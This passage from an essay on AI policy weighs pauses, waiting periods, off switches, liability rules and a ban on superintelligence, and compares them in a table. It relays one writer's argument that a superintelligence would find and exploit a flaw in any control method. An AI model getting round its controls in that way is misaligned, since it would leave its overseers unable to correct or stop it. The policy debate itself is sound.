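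Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That reason would disappear if everyone paused, so Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would then want a pause. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei should say which objection he relies on.

### Whether slowing down only changes the date

Supporters of a ban criticise these measures as inadequate. Miotti writes that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt goes further in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He argues that every method of controlling a superintelligence would have some small flaw, which the machine would find, and that partial safety measures therefore encourage people to carry on developing AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist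 whose work Hunt relies on, told him that AI safety research might raise the chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent.

Hunt asks for a worldwide pause during a debate on safety, but if he is right that no safety method will ever work, only a permanent ban would help. If the methods can improve, a delay is valuable. Even a superintelligence that was bound to kill everyone would do less harm if it came ten years later, since eight billion people would have had ten more years of life.

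The disagreement that matters for policy is about how much time the work needs. Amodei speaks of a year or two. Lifland thinks it needs many years, far more than the American lead over China, so he wants a pause in AI research now, followed by an international agreement. He sees a slowdown in one country mainly as a way to buy time for negotiation.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | What it could prevent | What it costs | How easily people could undo it |
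|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause in large training runs | A few months of progress, or much less if research continues | Later benefits, and ground lost to anyone who does not join | It ends by itself |
| Voluntary pacing | Some hasty training and launches | Part of a company's lead | The company can stop at any time |
| Compulsory 60 to 90-day wait before new models do AI research | The fastest forms of an intelligence explosion | Slower research | Congress would have to repeal it |
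| Review before release | Misuse of products on sale | Weeks of delay, and a risk of favouritism | The president can cancel today's version; a law would last longer |
| Off switch | Further harm from an incident that people have noticed | Engineering work and sudden loss of service | Congress could repeal it, but companies might keep the switch |
| Liability and reporting | Careless harm that a company can afford to pay for | Legal costs and embarrassment | Legislatures or courts would have to change the law |
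| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Superintelligence itself, if everyone obeys | Whatever only superintelligence could provide | Repeal is easy on paper, but needs a majority willing to take the risk |

A measure that is easy to undo is easy to correct if it turns out to be a mistake, but also easy to drop when a company or government is under pressure to hurry. Anthropic's original promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years and ended just as its models were approaching the thresholds. A law is harder both to correct and to drop.

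An off switch and reporting rules would impose little burden even if superintelligence were a century away, so people who disagree about the danger could support both. They would hardly slow AI development. The waiting period is the least burdensome measure here that acts directly on the feedback loop, and so far it exists only as a proposal and as a two-week experiment that one company is running on itself.
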